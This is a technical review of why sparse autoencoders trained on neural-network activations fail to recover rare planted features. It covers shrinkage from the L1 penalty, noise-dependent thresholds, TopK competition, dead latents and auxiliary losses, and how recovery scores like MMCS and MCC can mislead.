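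| Relation of B to A | B's firing probability when A is on | B's firing probability when A is off | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | A alone |
| B needs A | 0.2 | 0 | A plus about a quarter as much of B |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | A plus some of B at a low L1 penalty, A alone at a high one |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | A minus some of B |

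The squared error explains the quarter in the second row. If a latent has no biases and uses the same direction in its encoder and decoder, one that matches A exactly misses B on 5% of samples, which leaves an error of 0.05. The best direction for such a latent contains 0.24 of B for every 1 of A and lowers the error to 0.038. This direction has a cosine of 0.97 with A and 0.23 with B, so a recovery test would count A as found and B as missed.

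Hedging therefore doesn't recover rare features. If B fired on only 1% of the samples with A, the best latent would contain only about 0.01 of B. A large number of such rare features could still make the common latents noisier, because each latent can contain small pieces of many missing features.

When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE a second latent, it learned both features correctly when they were positively or negatively correlated. When B can occur only when A does, the sparsity penalty causes a different fault in the two-latent SAE. In SynthSAEBench, the SAEs have a quarter as many latents as there are features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations between features, explained variance rose, but the latents became slightly worse at detecting their features.

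Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs and continuing training. If the old latents contained pieces of features that the new ones took over, the old latents' decoder columns should shift along the new latents' directions. They shifted by more than chance at every width tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and by far the most in the narrow SAEs. In one case, the researchers added a single latent, which came to fire on style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of that direction tracked "rel", the HTML attribute that links a page to its style sheets and other files.

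Shi and colleagues caution that a merged latent is an error only relative to a stated target. If the experimenter made the activations by summing planted features directly, the target is the list of those features. But a toy network may itself have merged two features, in which case a dictionary that reproduces the merger describes the network correctly.

Mixing can also happen when the SAE has a latent for every feature but can't use enough of them at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 50 perpendicular features, with about 11 active per sample on average, and trained SAEs that could use only 5 latents on average. The trained SAE mixed correlated features and had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true directions under the same limit.

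They also work through a smaller case with two latents, only one of which may fire at a time. Feature A fires alone on 40% of samples, A and B fire together on another 40%, and neither fires on the rest. With one latent for A and one for B, the error is 0.4, because the SAE misses one of the two features whenever both are on. Changing A's latent to a 60:40 mixture of A and B lowers the error to 0.154. This example keeps the other latent fixed at B. If both latents can change, one for A and one for A plus B reduce the error to zero. The latent closest to B then has a cosine of only 0.71 with it, so B would count as missed at a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9 even though the reconstruction is perfect.

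## What the sparsity penalty adds

The squared error leads sparse dictionaries to miss rare features, and the L1 penalty does not seem to add to this effect. A latent incurs the penalty only when it fires, so a latent for a rare feature is penalized only as often as it helps reconstruction. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, yet they still missed most of the long tail in tests by Korznikov and colleagues, who attribute the misses to the reconstruction objective.

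### Shrinkage

Suppose a latent points exactly along a feature of strength c, and no other feature is on. When the feature fires, the loss depends on the latent's activation z:

(c − z)² + λz

The loss is lowest at z = c − λ/2, or at zero if c is below λ/2. The penalty therefore subtracts the same amount, λ/2, from every activation, an effect called shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a single feature of strength 1 with λ = 1, which the SAE reconstructs at 1/2.

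Without the latent, the loss on such a sample is c². The latent lowers the average loss over all samples by

p(c − λ/2)²

This is positive whenever c is above λ/2, however small p is. With λ = 0.2, the penalty removes 19% of the value of a latent for a feature of strength 1, whether the feature fires on one in 10 samples or one in 100,000. It removes 56% at strength 0.3 and all of it at strength 0.1. A penalty on the number of active latents, as in a JumpReLU SAE, gives p(c² − λ) instead. Features weaker than √λ disappear and the rest keep their full strength. Here too, p multiplies the whole expression.

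The penalty can still widen the gap between common and rare features if the rare ones are also weaker. In SynthSAEBench, the strongest features are worth 1.56 times as much as the weakest at equal frequency. A penalty as large as λ = 2 would raise this ratio only to 1.78, which is small compared with the differences in frequency.

Values of λ from different papers are hard to compare. *Fixing feature suppression in SAEs* (2024), for example, averages the squared error over the layer's d dimensions instead of summing it, which raises the cut from λ/2 to λd/2. Its SAEs for Pythia-70m, a small language model, used λ = 0.002 and d = 512. By this formula, the penalty lowers every activation by about 0.51 and sets any weaker than that to zero.

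In those SAEs the average reconstruction was less than 90% as long as the original activation in every layer but the last. The researchers then froze the encoder, dropped the penalty and trained further to rescale the latents and adjust the decoder. The scaling factor had a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of a latent's firing frequency and −0.71 with the logarithm of its strength, so the penalty had suppressed frequent, weak latents most. If it had hit rare features hardest, rare latents would have needed the most scaling up. The simple formula predicts the effect of strength but no effect of frequency, so it is incomplete. The researchers left out the latents that almost never fired, which were essentially dead, so the measurement covers only features whose latents survived training.

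Bal measured shrinkage on planted features by fixing each SAE's decoder and set of active latents and refitting only the activations. At an L0 of about 4, refitting raised the L1 SAE's activations by 22.5% on average and removed 91% of its squared error. It changed the TopK SAE's average activation by no more than 0.05%. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) had also reported that refitting tended to raise activations in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs.

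Shrinkage doesn't explain why Bal's best L1 SAE missed 5 of the 22 represented features. At λ = 0.1 the cut is 0.05, and Bal's features have strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the cut would silence about 5% of each feature's firings. The penalty probably also changed the directions that the SAE learned. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that rescaling the activations of an L1 SAE after training does not fully repair it, and they suggest that worse encoder and decoder directions are the reason. Their Gated SAE applies the penalty only to the part of the encoder that detects a feature, not to the part that estimates its strength.

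### How noise affects rare features

So far the feature has fired alone. In a crowded layer, other active features overlap with its direction, so the reading along that direction is c or 0 plus some interference. An idealised calculation shows what this does. Suppose the interference is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and the latent outputs c when the reading clears a threshold and zero otherwise. A false firing and a missed firing both add c² to the squared error, so the latent should fire when the feature is more likely to be on than off. That puts the best threshold at

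c/2 + (σ²/c) ln((1 − p)/p)

The c/2 is the midpoint between the readings for "off" and "on". The logarithm raises the threshold for rare features, because a high reading is then more likely to be an accident. With σ = 0.15:

| Firing probability | Best threshold, c = 1 | True firings missed, c = 1 | Best threshold, c = 0.5 | True firings missed, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1% | 0.35 | 16% |
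| 0.001 | 0.66 | 1% | 0.56 | 66% |
| 0.00001 | 0.76 | 5% | 0.77 | 96% |

In this setting, a latent can catch 95% of a strong feature's firings even when the feature is on only once in 100,000 samples. It can also detect a feature half as strong if that feature is common. But as the weaker feature gets rarer, the best threshold soon exceeds its strength, and the latent misses most of its firings.

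All of this happens without a sparsity penalty. With one, firing lowers the expected loss only if the probability that the feature is on exceeds 1/2 + λ/(2c). For c = 1 and λ = 0.2, the required probability rises from 50% to 60%, which raises the threshold by about 0.01. This increase is the same at every p. It is larger for the weaker feature, about 0.04, so here too the penalty's effect depends on the feature's strength.

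The same logarithm appears in the inference rule of *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, which models each latent as on or off. Each latent rests at its feature's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and turns on only if the evidence in the activation outweighs that value. For a single feature in noise, this gives exactly the same threshold.

An SAE that used the common feature's threshold of 0.55 for the rarest feature would produce about 13 false firings for every true one. *Fixing feature suppression in SAEs* describes a related problem called regression dilution. The rarer a feature is, the larger the share of its latent's firings that are false ones caused by neighbouring features, and a noisy input leads the SAE to learn a smaller activation. This underestimate looks like shrinkage, but it would occur even with λ = 0.

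The amount of interference therefore matters much more than the penalty. If m other features of strength 1 are active in random directions in d dimensions, σ is about √(m/d). A σ of 0.15 corresponds to about 17 active features in 768 dimensions. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, as in the data of Korznikov and colleagues, σ is about 0.45 if all features are equally strong. The best threshold for a feature with c = 1 and p = 0.001 is then 1.88, and the latent would miss about 98% of the feature's firings.

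A better inference method could lower σ, because interference comes from other features that the SAE may have detected, not from random noise. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* proves that a one-layer encoder can't take full advantage of this. If a feature's direction partly overlaps with another's, no function of a single weighted sum of the activation gives the correct probability that the feature is on. The encoder would have to account for how well the other feature already explains the reading.

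The calculation also assumes that a latent jumps straight from zero to c, as a JumpReLU latent nearly can. An ordinary ReLU latent's output rises continuously from zero at its threshold, so if training raises the threshold to avoid false firings, the output also falls unless the encoder weights grow to compensate.

### Competition for slots in TopK

Suppose a TopK SAE keeps three latents per sample, and five features are on with strengths 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3. If each feature has its own latent, the SAE drops the two weakest. It would keep the feature of strength 0.4 on a sample with only two other active features. The ranking doesn't depend on how often a feature fires, so one that fires once in 100,000 samples at strength 1 gets a slot every time, if a latent already points along its direction.

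Getting a latent to point in the feature's direction is harder. A latent that matches the feature only roughly activates less strongly, so better-trained latents can push it out of the top k. Bal notes that a latent that stops making the top k also stops receiving gradient. A TopK SAE therefore avoids shrinkage but can still fail to learn a rare feature.

BatchTopK is also limited by its use of a single cut-off for all latents after training. In the calculation above, the best threshold for a feature of strength 1 ranged from 0.55 to 0.76 depending on its frequency. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this is partly why JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0 when they used latents from a language model's SAEs as classifiers. A BatchTopK latent can partly compensate for the shared cut-off, because its encoder weights and bias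 can shift the reading that the cut-off applies to.

### When sparsity pressure does cost a rare feature

Experimenters usually choose λ to reach a target L0, and the same λ applies to every latent. A lower target needs a higher λ, which removes more weak features, including any rare ones. A lower target can also leave more latents dead, and so unable to represent any feature, rare or common. In the experiments in *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs all had many dead latents at the lowest L0 values, and the share of dead latents fell roughly exponentially as L0 rose.

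An L0 below the true number of active features also distorts the latents that remain. In the example where an SAE could use only 5 latents for about 11 active features, every latent was distorted, but those for high-frequency features were distorted most. In a smaller test with five features, two of them active on average per sample, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution and set its L0 to 1.8 instead of 2. Training moved it away from that solution. One feature was positively correlated with the other four, and the latents for those four each took on a piece of it.

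The L0 at the start of training also matters. SAEs that started with L0 too high and came down to the correct value learned the right features. SAEs that started too low and came up to it still had many wrong latents at the end, so checking only the final L0 would miss the problem.

Absorption is the clearest way the penalty can spoil a rare feature. Chanin and colleagues describe a latent for US cities that fails to fire on New York and Detroit, where a latent for the specific city fires instead. Absorption requires a hierarchy of parent and child features.

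If a parent and a child feature have perpendicular directions and strength 1, and each has its own latent, the sparsity penalty on a sample that contains both is 2λ. If the child's latent instead points halfway between the two directions, and the parent's latent is inactive whenever the child is present, a single activation of √2 reconstructs both features and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The squared error is the same in both cases, so even a small λ favours the second arrangement, as does a limit on the number of active latents.

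Here the latent for the rare child feature has taken on part of the common parent feature, and its cosine with the child's direction is now 0.71. The child hasn't disappeared into the parent's latent, but a recovery test with a threshold of 0.8 would count it as missed. The test would count the parent as found, although the parent's latent no longer fires on some samples that contain the parent.

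*Sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption* derives the same incentive from the gradient. More absorption lowers the sparsity loss whenever the two features sometimes occur together. If the child can also fire alone, the merged latent adds the absent parent to the reconstruction, and the resulting squared error discourages absorption. *Toy models of feature absorption in SAEs* found that absorption can still happen when the child sometimes fires alone, depending on how strong the sparsity penalty is.

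There is little data on how a feature's frequency relates to its absorption. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) compared 26 features of the language model Gemma-2-2B, one for each first letter of a word. Rare letters such as Q, J and X had absorption rates below 0.1, and the rank correlation between frequency and absorption was 0.40, so common letters tended to have slightly higher rates. But the letters are the parent features in this test, which was designed to check a training method for reducing absorption, so the result doesn't show what happens to rare child features in an ordinary SAE.

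A comparison that kept the L1 penalty and changed the data gives better evidence of how much the penalty contributes to missed features. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) continued training one language-model SAE on general web text and another on text selected for its similarity to physics papers. Both used the L1 loss. At an L0 of 100, the latents of the SAE trained on the selected text covered a much larger share of the rare words in physics papers. Muhamed and colleagues say that SAEs usually miss rare concepts because they are trained on general-purpose data and on the average loss, which frequent concepts dominate.

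### Rare together and rare alone

Theory seems to contradict all this by making sparsity the condition for success. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, derive a closed-form solution for SAEs trained on superposed features and conclude that an SAE fully recovers the features only when they are extremely sparse. Their SAE has no biases and uses the same weights in the encoder and decoder. If the network stores the planted values f as x = Wf, and its directions form opposite pairs or polygons, their solution is an SAE whose encoder is Wᵀ, with latents

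z = ReLU(WᵀWf)

In one example from Cui and colleagues, one feature has its own dimension and two others point in opposite directions along another. The true values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the latent values are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which they call feature shrinking. In another example, three features form a triangle in two dimensions, and the true values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.3, 0 and 0, which they call feature vanishing.

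The analysis leaves out the L1 penalty, so these effects don't depend on λ. They come from interference between features and disappear if only one feature is on. Some of the loss also happens in the network, before the activation reaches the SAE. With the opposite pair, the activation contains only the difference, 0.2, so no SAE could recover 1.0 and 0.8. In the triangle, the three directions sum to zero, so the activation is the same as for the values 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The one-layer encoder causes only the further drop from those values to 0.3, 0 and 0.

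The closed form also has a problem with polygons, such as the triangle example, where it leaves a squared error of 0.03. An SAE with four latents, in two opposite pairs along any two perpendicular axes, reconstructs every activation exactly, so the closed form can't be the best solution at that width. The same construction works in 20 dimensions with 40 latents. Sparsity pressure is meant to prevent this kind of copying.

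Cui and colleagues prove full recovery as the firing probability goes to zero, provided that no two feature directions have a positive overlap. At most two features per dimension can meet that condition, so the pentagon, with five features in two dimensions, fails it. Their experiment far exceeded this limit, with 200 features in 20 dimensions. Fewer features activated the same latent as the features became sparser, which supports the idea that sparsity helps recovery even where the theorem doesn't apply. Other training methods may do better in theory. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves full recovery, under its own statistical model, for a method that controls how often each latent fires by adjusting its bias.

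The apparent conflict with the evidence on rare features comes from two different meanings of rarity. Cui and colleagues give every feature the same firing probability, so "sparser" means that all the features become rarer together. As with two features stored in one dimension, this reduces interference faster than it reduces the benefit of representing a feature. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) also makes this point. In a long-tailed distribution, by contrast, a rare feature competes with common ones that fire as often as before.

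The threshold formula gives different results when every feature becomes rarer and when only one does. For a feature of strength 1 that fires with probability 0.001 in noise of σ = 0.15, the best threshold is 0.66 and the latent misses about 1% of firings. If every feature becomes ten times rarer, a tenth as many others are on at once, so σ falls to about 0.05, the best threshold drops to 0.52, and the latent misses almost no firings. If only this feature becomes ten times rarer, the noise stays the same, the best threshold rises to 0.71, and the latent misses 2.6% of firings.

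Older work on dictionary learning mostly avoided the case where some directions are used more often than others. *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning* (2023) describes its convergence theorem as the first known one that doesn't assume roughly equal use of all directions. *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation* (2020) had shown that, when usage is unequal, frequently used directions should overlap less than rarely used ones. It also predicted that the frequent directions would converge faster during learning.

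That difference in speed threatens a strong rare feature more than a few missed firings do. When all features are equally rare, longer training can make up for it, as Bal did with the toy networks. When one feature is much rarer than the rest, nearly every training sample improves the latents for other features, and its own latent may get too few examples to learn the feature's direction.

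## Too few examples: slow learning and dead latents

On each sample, gradient descent changes a latent's decoder column in proportion to

zⱼ (x − x̂)

which is the latent's activation times the remaining reconstruction error. If the latent is off, the update is zero, and so is the gradient for its encoder weights. A latent therefore moves towards a rare feature only on samples where the feature is present, the latent fires, and the other latents have left some of the feature unexplained.

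### How a latent learns a rare feature

On most other samples, common features pull the latent elsewhere. Suppose the features are independent and have strength 1, and a new latent has cosine aᵢ with feature i. The average pull on the latent towards feature i is roughly pᵢaᵢuᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that the feature is active and uᵢ is the share of it that the SAE doesn't yet reconstruct. If the latent starts with a cosine of 0.5 to a rare feature (p = 0.0005) and 0.05 to a common one (p = 0.4), the common feature pulls 80 times as hard before either is reconstructed. The rare feature pulls harder only once other latents have reconstructed about 99% of the common feature.

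Learning is slow even without this competition. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* compares how long different decoder directions take to reduce their error by the same fraction. Under plain gradient descent with fixed latent activations, the ratio of the slowest time to the fastest is at least the ratio of the highest latent firing frequency to the lowest. For the planted frequencies in SynthSAEBench, this lower bound is 800.

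Most SAEs train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's average gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. Near the solution, the average gradient is proportional to p, while the typical size comes mostly from sampling noise and is proportional to √p. The step is therefore still proportional to √p, which reduces the factor of 800 to about 28.

Slow learning is a different problem from a shortage of examples. Suppose a researcher could pick out n samples that contain a given feature, average them and subtract the overall mean. If m other features of equal strength are active on each sample, the result has a cosine of about 1/√(1 + m/n) with the feature. SynthSAEBench has about 34 features active at once, so 145 samples would give a cosine of 0.9. Collecting 145 examples of its rarest feature takes 290,000 samples, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train on 200 million. Their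 data therefore contain plenty of examples of every planted feature, even if the SAE learns slowly from them. For a feature with p = 10⁻⁶, collecting 145 examples would take 145 million samples, so a run of 200 million would barely contain enough.

In one experiment, *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) changed only the decoder updates of TopK SAEs, rescaling them to account for how often latents fire individually and together. The average cosine between planted features and their matched latents rose from 0.167 to 0.480, with gains on all three random seeds. This average doesn't separate rare features from common ones, but such a large gain suggests that uneven learning speeds were a serious obstacle.

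### How latents die

The L1 penalty also gives no gradient to a latent that never fires, so it can recover only if something else changes, such as the bias that all latents share or the activations of competing latents.

Many latents are already inactive before training starts. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with the same settings on models of language, images, proteins and genomes. For every language model they could train an SAE with no dead latents, but on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, over 70% of latents were dead.

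They trace the difference to the average activation μ. A latent with encoder direction w starts with the reading

w · μ + w · (x − μ)

The left-hand part is the same for every input. If it is negative enough, no input can bring the reading above zero. Simon and colleagues measure this risk by γ, the length of μ divided by the overall size of the variation around it. Over 100,000 samples, the predicted share of latents that never get above zero is Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is almost zero at γ = 1, 20% at γ = 5 and 39% at γ = 15, and it approaches half as γ grows.

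TopK competition leaves more latents dead. When the constant part dominates, the same k latents are selected on every input. With k = 64 and 8,192 latents, up to 99.2% of the dictionary can then be dead at the start of training.

Latents that were dead because others outranked them in TopK mostly came back within about 200,000 steps, as the higher-ranked latents' activations shrank. Latents with permanently negative readings recovered much more slowly, because the shared bias first had to learn μ. When γ was 30 or more, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps.

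Starting the bias at the centre of the activations avoids the wait. Simon and colleagues tested this on 100 planted features in 50 dimensions, with 100 latents and γ = 40. The average best cosine with the planted features was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without it. 100 random directions would score about 0.35, so the SAE without centring had learned almost nothing about the features. All the planted features fired equally often, so dead latents can cause an SAE to miss features even when none is rare. SynthSAEBench's published settings put γ well below 1, so its dead latents must have another cause.

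Simon and colleagues found that a high learning rate or a strong sparsity penalty can also kill latents during training, even when all of them start alive. Latents for rare features may be especially vulnerable to the learning rate because of how Adam scales their updates. When a latent is inactive for a long time, Adam's estimate of its typical gradient size shrinks, so the next gradient is very large by comparison. At Adam's usual settings, that one gradient can move each weight by about 30 times the learning rate over the following steps. If other features made the latent fire falsely, the resulting update could move it to where no input activates it.

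The L1 penalty is most likely to kill latents early in training, when their directions are still poor. If a latent has cosine similarity a with a feature of strength c, firing lowers the loss only when ac is above λ/2. With c = 1 and λ = 0.4, the cosine has to exceed 0.2. A trained latent easily exceeds this, but one that starts at 0.15 doesn't, so training pushes it to stop firing. Penalty warm-up, which raises λ gradually from zero, gives latents time to align with features before the full penalty applies.

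Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, face a stronger version of this problem. Their SAE gives each latent its own penalty weight, which rises as the latent's average activation falls. A latent that rarely activates early in training could soon reach the maximum penalty and never recover, so they start with equal weights and introduce the differences later. This protects latents that learn slowly, but the method still seems likely to work against rare features. Average activation is firing probability times strength, so a perfect latent for a feature with p = 0.001 has an average 100 times lower than an equally strong one with p = 0.1. It therefore gets a heavier penalty weight, whereas an ordinary L1 SAE would weight both latents equally.

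A TopK SAE with a small k has few active latents on each sample. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that sparser TopK SAEs took much longer to revive their dead latents, and that some never fully did. Overlapping features can make dead latents more common. When Chaudhry and colleagues gave all 1,024 planted directions a large shared component, over 95% of the latents in TopK SAEs died at typical sparsity levels, compared with about 41% in their own design. Neither SAE had a method for reviving latents. If the planted strengths were all positive, the shared component also gave the activations a large mean, so this may partly be the failure that Simon and colleagues describe.

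### Dead latents without missed features, and the reverse

A dead latent is wasted capacity, which is different from a failure to recover a feature. *Broken Latents*, a study of SAEs in toy models, describes a case with four planted features and eight latents. A perfect SAE would learn all four features and leave the other four latents dead. In SynthSAEBench, by contrast, an SAE whose latents all worked perfectly would still miss three quarters of the features.

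A latent can also be wasted because it nearly duplicates another, which a count of dead latents doesn't detect. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 12,288 directions, computing each sample's activations by optimisation instead of with an encoder. On the language model Pythia-160M, the basic version needed a strong sparsity penalty and ended with 9,767 dead directions. Correcting the activations for shrinkage before each dictionary update allowed a weaker penalty and left no dead directions, but 3,191 were near-copies of others. On the image model CLIP, the basic version had no dead directions but 9,270 duplicates, about three quarters of the dictionary.

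### When a working latent counts as dead

Nobody can observe that a latent will never fire, only that it hasn't fired within some window of N samples. A perfect latent for a feature with firing probability p stays silent through the whole window with probability

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

For p = 10⁻⁶ and a million samples, this is 37%.

Researchers use very different windows. Simon and colleagues call a latent dead after 256,000 silent samples during training, and use 100,000 samples for their final counts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a million. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) waits for 10 million. The right-hand column of this table applies each window to a hypothetical perfect dictionary for the 3,200 long-tailed features of Korznikov and colleagues:

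| Window (samples) | Chance of silence, p = 10⁻⁵ | Chance of silence, p = 10⁻⁶ | Perfect latents counted as dead, out of 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 37% | 90% | about 290 |
| 256,000 | 8% | 77% | about 105 |
| 1 million | 0.005% | 37% | about 4 |
| 10 million | almost 0 | 0.005% | 0 |

Simon and colleagues justify the shortest window by showing that their death rates level off at around 100,000 samples. This is reasonable for latents that an offset keeps permanently below zero, but less convincing for a dictionary with many rare features. A latent that fires once in a million samples would usually look dead after both 100,000 and 200,000 samples.

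Wrongly counting a latent as dead does more harm when training acts on the count. In resampling, the training code gives each latent counted as dead a new direction. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version that finds the sample with the largest reconstruction error in the current batch and resets the latent using that error. If the latent was a good detector of a rare feature, the SAE loses that detector, and the new direction probably represents something else.

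In 200 million samples, a feature with p = 10⁻⁵ fires about 2,000 times, and about 150 of the gaps between firings are longer than 256,000 samples. A training run that continuously checked for latents that had been inactive for that long would mark even a perfect latent for this feature as dead about 150 times.

### Reviving latents with an auxiliary loss

An auxiliary loss retrains dead latents without erasing them. The usual version, AuxK, comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. The SAE first reconstructs the activation as usual, which leaves an error e = x − x̂. The dead latents with the highest readings on that sample, up to a set number, then produce their own reconstruction ê of this error. Training adds

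α ‖e − ê‖²

to the loss, where α is a small weight (1/32 in the experiments of Simon and colleagues). The code treats e as a fixed target, so the extra gradient trains the dead latents without changing the latents that produced x̂. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso let up to 384 dead latents take part, half the number of dimensions, and reduce the weight when fewer than that are dead.

The error e contains whatever the live latents miss, so AuxK can steer dead latents towards missing features. But its loss is again a squared error averaged over samples, so errors that occur in many samples affect these latents more than a rare feature does. A latent that AuxK revives may just refine a feature that the dictionary already has.

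AuxK also can't revive a latent whose pre-activation is negative on every sample, because the auxiliary loss applies a ReLU first. Simon and colleagues found that AuxK mainly prevented new deaths while the TopK competition was settling, and did little for latents that started below zero. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead after ordinary training, about 25% with AuxK, and almost none with centring.

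Reviving every dead latent may hardly change the reconstruction. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), an SAE had 286 dead latents without AuxK and none with it, but reconstruction quality was about the same. The revived latents may have learned features too rare to affect the average error, or they may have learned nothing useful. That model has no planted features to check them against.

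Matryoshka SAEs need a different target for the auxiliary loss because each nested portion of the dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself. The first 128 latents leave a much larger error than all 4,096 do. Standard AuxK trains a dead latent among those 128 on the small error of the full SAE, which contains little information about what the first 128 fail to reconstruct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore compute a separate auxiliary loss for each portion, which trains the dead latents added by that portion to reconstruct its error. This gave better SAEs with fewer dead latents, especially at low L0, but some latents still died.

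### Dead latents in a dictionary that is too small

The number of dead latents in SynthSAEBench depends heavily on the type of SAE. Matryoshka SAEs had the most, and BatchTopK SAEs had more at an L0 of 15 than at higher settings, although both types used an auxiliary loss. An L0 of 15 is less than half the number of planted features active on an average sample, so competition for slots is severe. L1 SAEs used no auxiliary loss, but dead latents were not a problem for them as long as the penalty warmed up, which it did over the first third of training.

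Matching-pursuit SAEs had no dead latents at any setting, because they have no separate encoder that can get stuck below zero. Their latents still matched the planted features poorly, so this is another case where recovery failed without any dead latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the dead latents in the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs still fired occasionally, but far less than once per million samples. They suggest that training had settled into a poor local minimum. Even the rarest planted feature fires about 500 times per million samples, so these latents can't have been good detectors of rare features that seemed dead only because the window was too short.

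These results limit a rule of thumb from 2022. In Conjecture's experiments with L1 SAEs, dead latents almost never appeared when the dictionary had no more latents than there were planted features. They began to appear when the dictionary or the penalty became too large. The largest dictionary and strongest penalty that produced no dead latents fell in the range where recovery was best. Conjecture suggested researchers could look for this point in real networks, where the number of features is unknown.

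SynthSAEBench reports dead latents in a dictionary with a quarter as many latents as there are features, so dead latents don't show that a dictionary has more latents than there are features to find. In planted data, Simon and colleagues also found that most latents were dead when the numbers of latents and features were equal.

The rule may still work for L1 SAEs. Those in SynthSAEBench had far fewer latents than features and no problem with dead latents, as the rule predicts, and the counterexamples all come from SAEs that select latents by competition. Conjecture also named excessive sparsity pressure as a cause of dead latents, and setting L0 to 15 when 34 features are active is arguably the same mistake. A researcher who finds dead latents should therefore check the L0 and the centring of the activations before deciding that the dictionary is too large.

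## Recovery measured on long-tailed planted features

A dictionary can have no dead latents and still lack most of the features, so researchers measure recovery by comparing its directions with the planted ones. On long-tailed data, their results range from 7% to almost complete recovery. The studies differ in their data, their SAEs and how they score recovery, and a dictionary with a perfect score may still lack most of the features.

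### What each score averages over

Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), the score that Conjecture used, averages each planted feature's highest cosine with any latent:

MMCS = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, wⱼ)

Here N is the number of planted features, dᵢ is the direction of feature i and wⱼ is decoder column j.

The matched score from SynthSAEBench, MCC (mean correlation coefficient), averages over the one-to-one pairing of latents and features that gives the highest total. With L latents, it is

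MCC = (1/min(L, N)) Σ |cos(dᵢ, wⱼ)|

where the sum runs over the pairs, so features without a pair don't count.

Suppose an experimenter plants 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, and an SAE learns 100 latents that each match a different feature exactly. The SAE's MCC is 1.0, although it lacks 900 features. The share of features recovered at a threshold of 0.8 is 10%. The SAE's MMCS is about 0.32, because each missing feature has, by chance, a cosine of around 0.25 with its nearest latent.

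*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* includes a control dictionary whose 4,096 latents are the first 4,096 planted features of SynthSAEBench, with exactly the right activations. It scores 1.0 on MCC by construction, even though it lacks the other 12,288 features.

The control also scores 1.0 on F1, which measures how well a latent detects its feature. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the latent's firings when the feature is present) and recall (the share of the feature's firings when the latent also fires). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compute F1 for each latent against the planted feature that best matches its direction, then average over latents. If they averaged over planted features instead and scored each one without a latent as zero, the control would score 0.25.

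MMCS does include the missing features, but it can reward a dictionary for blending. Compare two dictionaries of 4,096 latents for 16,384 nearly perpendicular features in 768 dimensions:

| Dictionary | MCC | MMCS | Features recovered at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each latent matches one feature exactly | 1.0 | 0.35 | 25% |
| Each latent is an equal blend of four features | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |

The blended dictionary has the higher MMCS even though it contains no planted feature. Only the share of planted features recovered at a cosine threshold accounts for missing features without crediting blends, but it counts a feature matched at a cosine of 0.79 as completely missed.

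Choi and colleagues also pair latents with planted features one-to-one, but their SAEs have as many latents as there are planted features, so the average includes every feature. They call this score decoder cosine similarity. They use "MCC" for the correlation between a latent's activations and the planted strengths, so their MCC isn't comparable with the one in SynthSAEBench.

### What a random dictionary scores

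Even an untrained dictionary scores above zero on every cosine average. In 100 dimensions, a random direction usually has a cosine within about 0.1 of zero with a planted feature, but the largest of 3,200 such cosines is typically about 0.35, so a dictionary of 3,200 random directions has an MMCS of about 0.35. In 768 dimensions, a random dictionary of similar size scores only about 0.13.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give an exact formula for this kind of overlap, which uses the Beta(1/2, (d − 1)/2) distribution of the squared cosine between two random directions. For the 16,384 features of SynthSAEBench, it gives the 0.15 they report. Their shortcut, √(ln N / d), gives 0.11 for the same data and 0.28 for 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions. It seems to lack a factor of √2, which would raise the results to 0.16 and 0.40, both slightly too high. An experimenter can get a more accurate chance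 level from the exact formula or by scoring a random dictionary.

### Making the tail steeper

In Conjecture's 2022 test, the features' firing probabilities decayed exponentially down the list, and their firings were correlated. With twice as many features as dimensions, L1 SAEs reached a high MMCS across an almost tenfold range of penalties. They also recovered nearly all the features when the dictionary had one to eight times as many latents as there were features, although larger dictionaries needed larger penalties.

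This showed that unequal frequencies alone don't prevent recovery. But an average over features could have hidden a few that were missed. If a tenth of the features had a best cosine of 0.2 and the rest had perfect matches, the MMCS would still be 0.92.

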